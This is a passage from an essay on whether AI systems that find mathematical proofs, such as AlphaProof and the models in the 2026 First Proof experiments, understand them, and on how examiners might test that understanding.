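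A defender of the strict view could reasonably say that Heegner's understanding counted because others could have shared it, whether or not they did. But a machine that can explain its proof to people also meets this condition, so the strict view differs from the ability view only about proofs that a machine could never explain to anyone. Even for those proofs, the definition leaves open whose minds have to share the objects. Hadari and Koberda's *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes building communities of AI systems that develop mathematics, to see how much of ours they would arrive at. Such a community could pass a concept between its members at least as faithfully as people do.

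### Telling finding from understanding

A machine can find a good proof without understanding it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove mention an early geometry program by Herbert Gelernter, which proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles by matching the triangle with its own mirror image. People find the proof ingenious, but whatever they admire in it played no part in the program's reasoning.

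Venkatesh discusses a more recent example by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem was to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only answer is a = b = 1. AlphaProof's key step was to use remainders after division by ab + 1, which is 7 if a = 2 and b = 3. For n = 5, the two expressions are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. For n = 6, they are 67 and 731, and neither is. The pattern repeats every six steps, so the greatest common divisor keeps changing.

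Venkatesh reached the same number by a longer route, working with one prime at a time. He has no idea why AlphaProof chose ab + 1, and suggests that it may simply have tried many numbers. But there is a reason to choose it, since setting n = −1 in the two expressions gives (ab + 1)/a and (ab + 1)/b. Remainders of powers repeat in a cycle, so some positive values of n behave like −1. If the cycle has length six, for example, n = 5 does.

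This suggests testing a system by changing the expressions to aⁿ + 2b and bⁿ + 2a. Someone who knows where ab + 1 came from will immediately try 2ab + 1. For a = 2 and b = 3, that is 13, and n = 11 gives 2,054 and 177,151, both multiples of 13. A system that found ab + 1 by trial would have to start searching again. The strongest models of late 2026 would almost certainly pass such a small test, but an examiner could ask the same kind of question about a long proof.

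Researchers can also damage a proof and ask a model to repair it. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment on machine-checked proofs about controlling a craft with thrusters. The researchers deleted the proofs of two cases, left a third as an example, and gave the model a written plan. The model failed all four attempts at one of the cases. When the researchers gave it one exact identity containing a 46-digit number, it proved both cases at the first attempt, in 84 and 94 seconds. It had already stated that identity in two of the failed attempts. Perhaps it didn't recognise that the identity was crucial, but the experiment is too small to show this, and the paper draws no conclusion about why the results differed.

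Gamburd describes more ambitious tests proposed by two leading mathematicians. Timothy Gowers wants to see machines prove theorems by surprising methods that "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis arguably comes close, since Dunn called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. But Gowers's test applies to the method, and a system could find a natural method without being able to explain what makes it natural.

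Peter Sarnak would give a system one of Ramanujan's conjectures in its original form, with no outside data or theory, and ask whether the conjecture is true. He expects the system to fail, because people proved this conjecture by first building large theories. This is a good test of theory-building but a very harsh test of understanding, because no human mathematician has had to start from nothing, and a student can understand a proof without being able to invent the theory behind it.

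### The evidence from 2026

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof. They posted ten problems from their own research, whose solutions they had not published, and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. The models together solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. Litt thought many of the correct ones were badly written, with unclear main ideas and little sign of theory-building.

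Bad writing is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, since people who understand a subject well can also write about it badly. An unclear main idea is more serious, because being able to pick out the main idea is part of understanding. But a model could bury the main idea in its text and still identify it when asked. Litt was judging the written solutions, and nobody questioned the models about them.

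The organisers ran a second round that spring with stricter rules. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that testers labelled the systems A, B, C and D so that referees didn't know whose work they were reading. Two or three referees gave each answer one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected, and separated mathematical mistakes from poor citation. The best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Referees could presumably follow a solution they would publish with minor revisions, so this round gives a little more evidence about readability than the first. The models still didn't have to defend or adapt their answers.

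By the autumn, models were writing better. Hadari and Koberda say that many of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October contain sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections between ideas. They warn that such a text doesn't show that the person who submits it understands it. It doesn't show that the model understands it either, which is why questioning the model matters. Hadari and Koberda describe understanding as a grasp clear enough "to permit meaningful interrogation". Kerr questions models informally, by asking for the main ideas of a proof and returning with questions, and a similar conversation with Astra led to Green's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. On proofs of that length, models can evidently explain ideas well enough for specialists to build on them.

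Explaining a formal proof is harder. *FormalTCS* (2026), a set of test problems in theoretical computer science, uses a model to draft a plain-language sketch of each verified proof. An expert then checks that the sketch is faithful and complete, and cuts unnecessary detail. The model also sees the original human-written paper, so it doesn't have to extract the ideas from the formal code alone.

The Riemann archive came with no such paper, which makes it the most demanding case so far. Rubinstein produced a guide within a day with the help of three AI systems, but even the second version lists what remains to be written. Models are far better at explaining what the hypothesis says. For *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 produced an interactive introduction that lets readers switch on one prime at a time and watch a product over primes build up the sum over all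 whole numbers. But Leonhard Euler found that connection in the eighteenth century, and a model can draw on many earlier explanations of it.

In early December 2026, no person or model had written a complete, readable account of the Riemann proof. This doesn't prove that Claude lacks understanding of it. Alpöge could describe the central idea before anyone had a full account. If that counts as partial understanding, Claude probably has some too, since it supplied part of the idea. It's hard to say how much, because nobody has published a test in which a model had to find the key steps in the 17 million lines, say where each assumption is needed, or repair a deliberate gap.

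It is also unclear which agent or group of agents should be tested for understanding. Thousands of agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and quite possibly none of them ever held the whole argument. If a community of mathematicians can collectively understand the classification of finite simple groups, a group of agents could understand a proof in the same way, provided that each part has an agent that understands it and some of them know how the parts fit together. A kernel's verdict does not show whether that condition holds.
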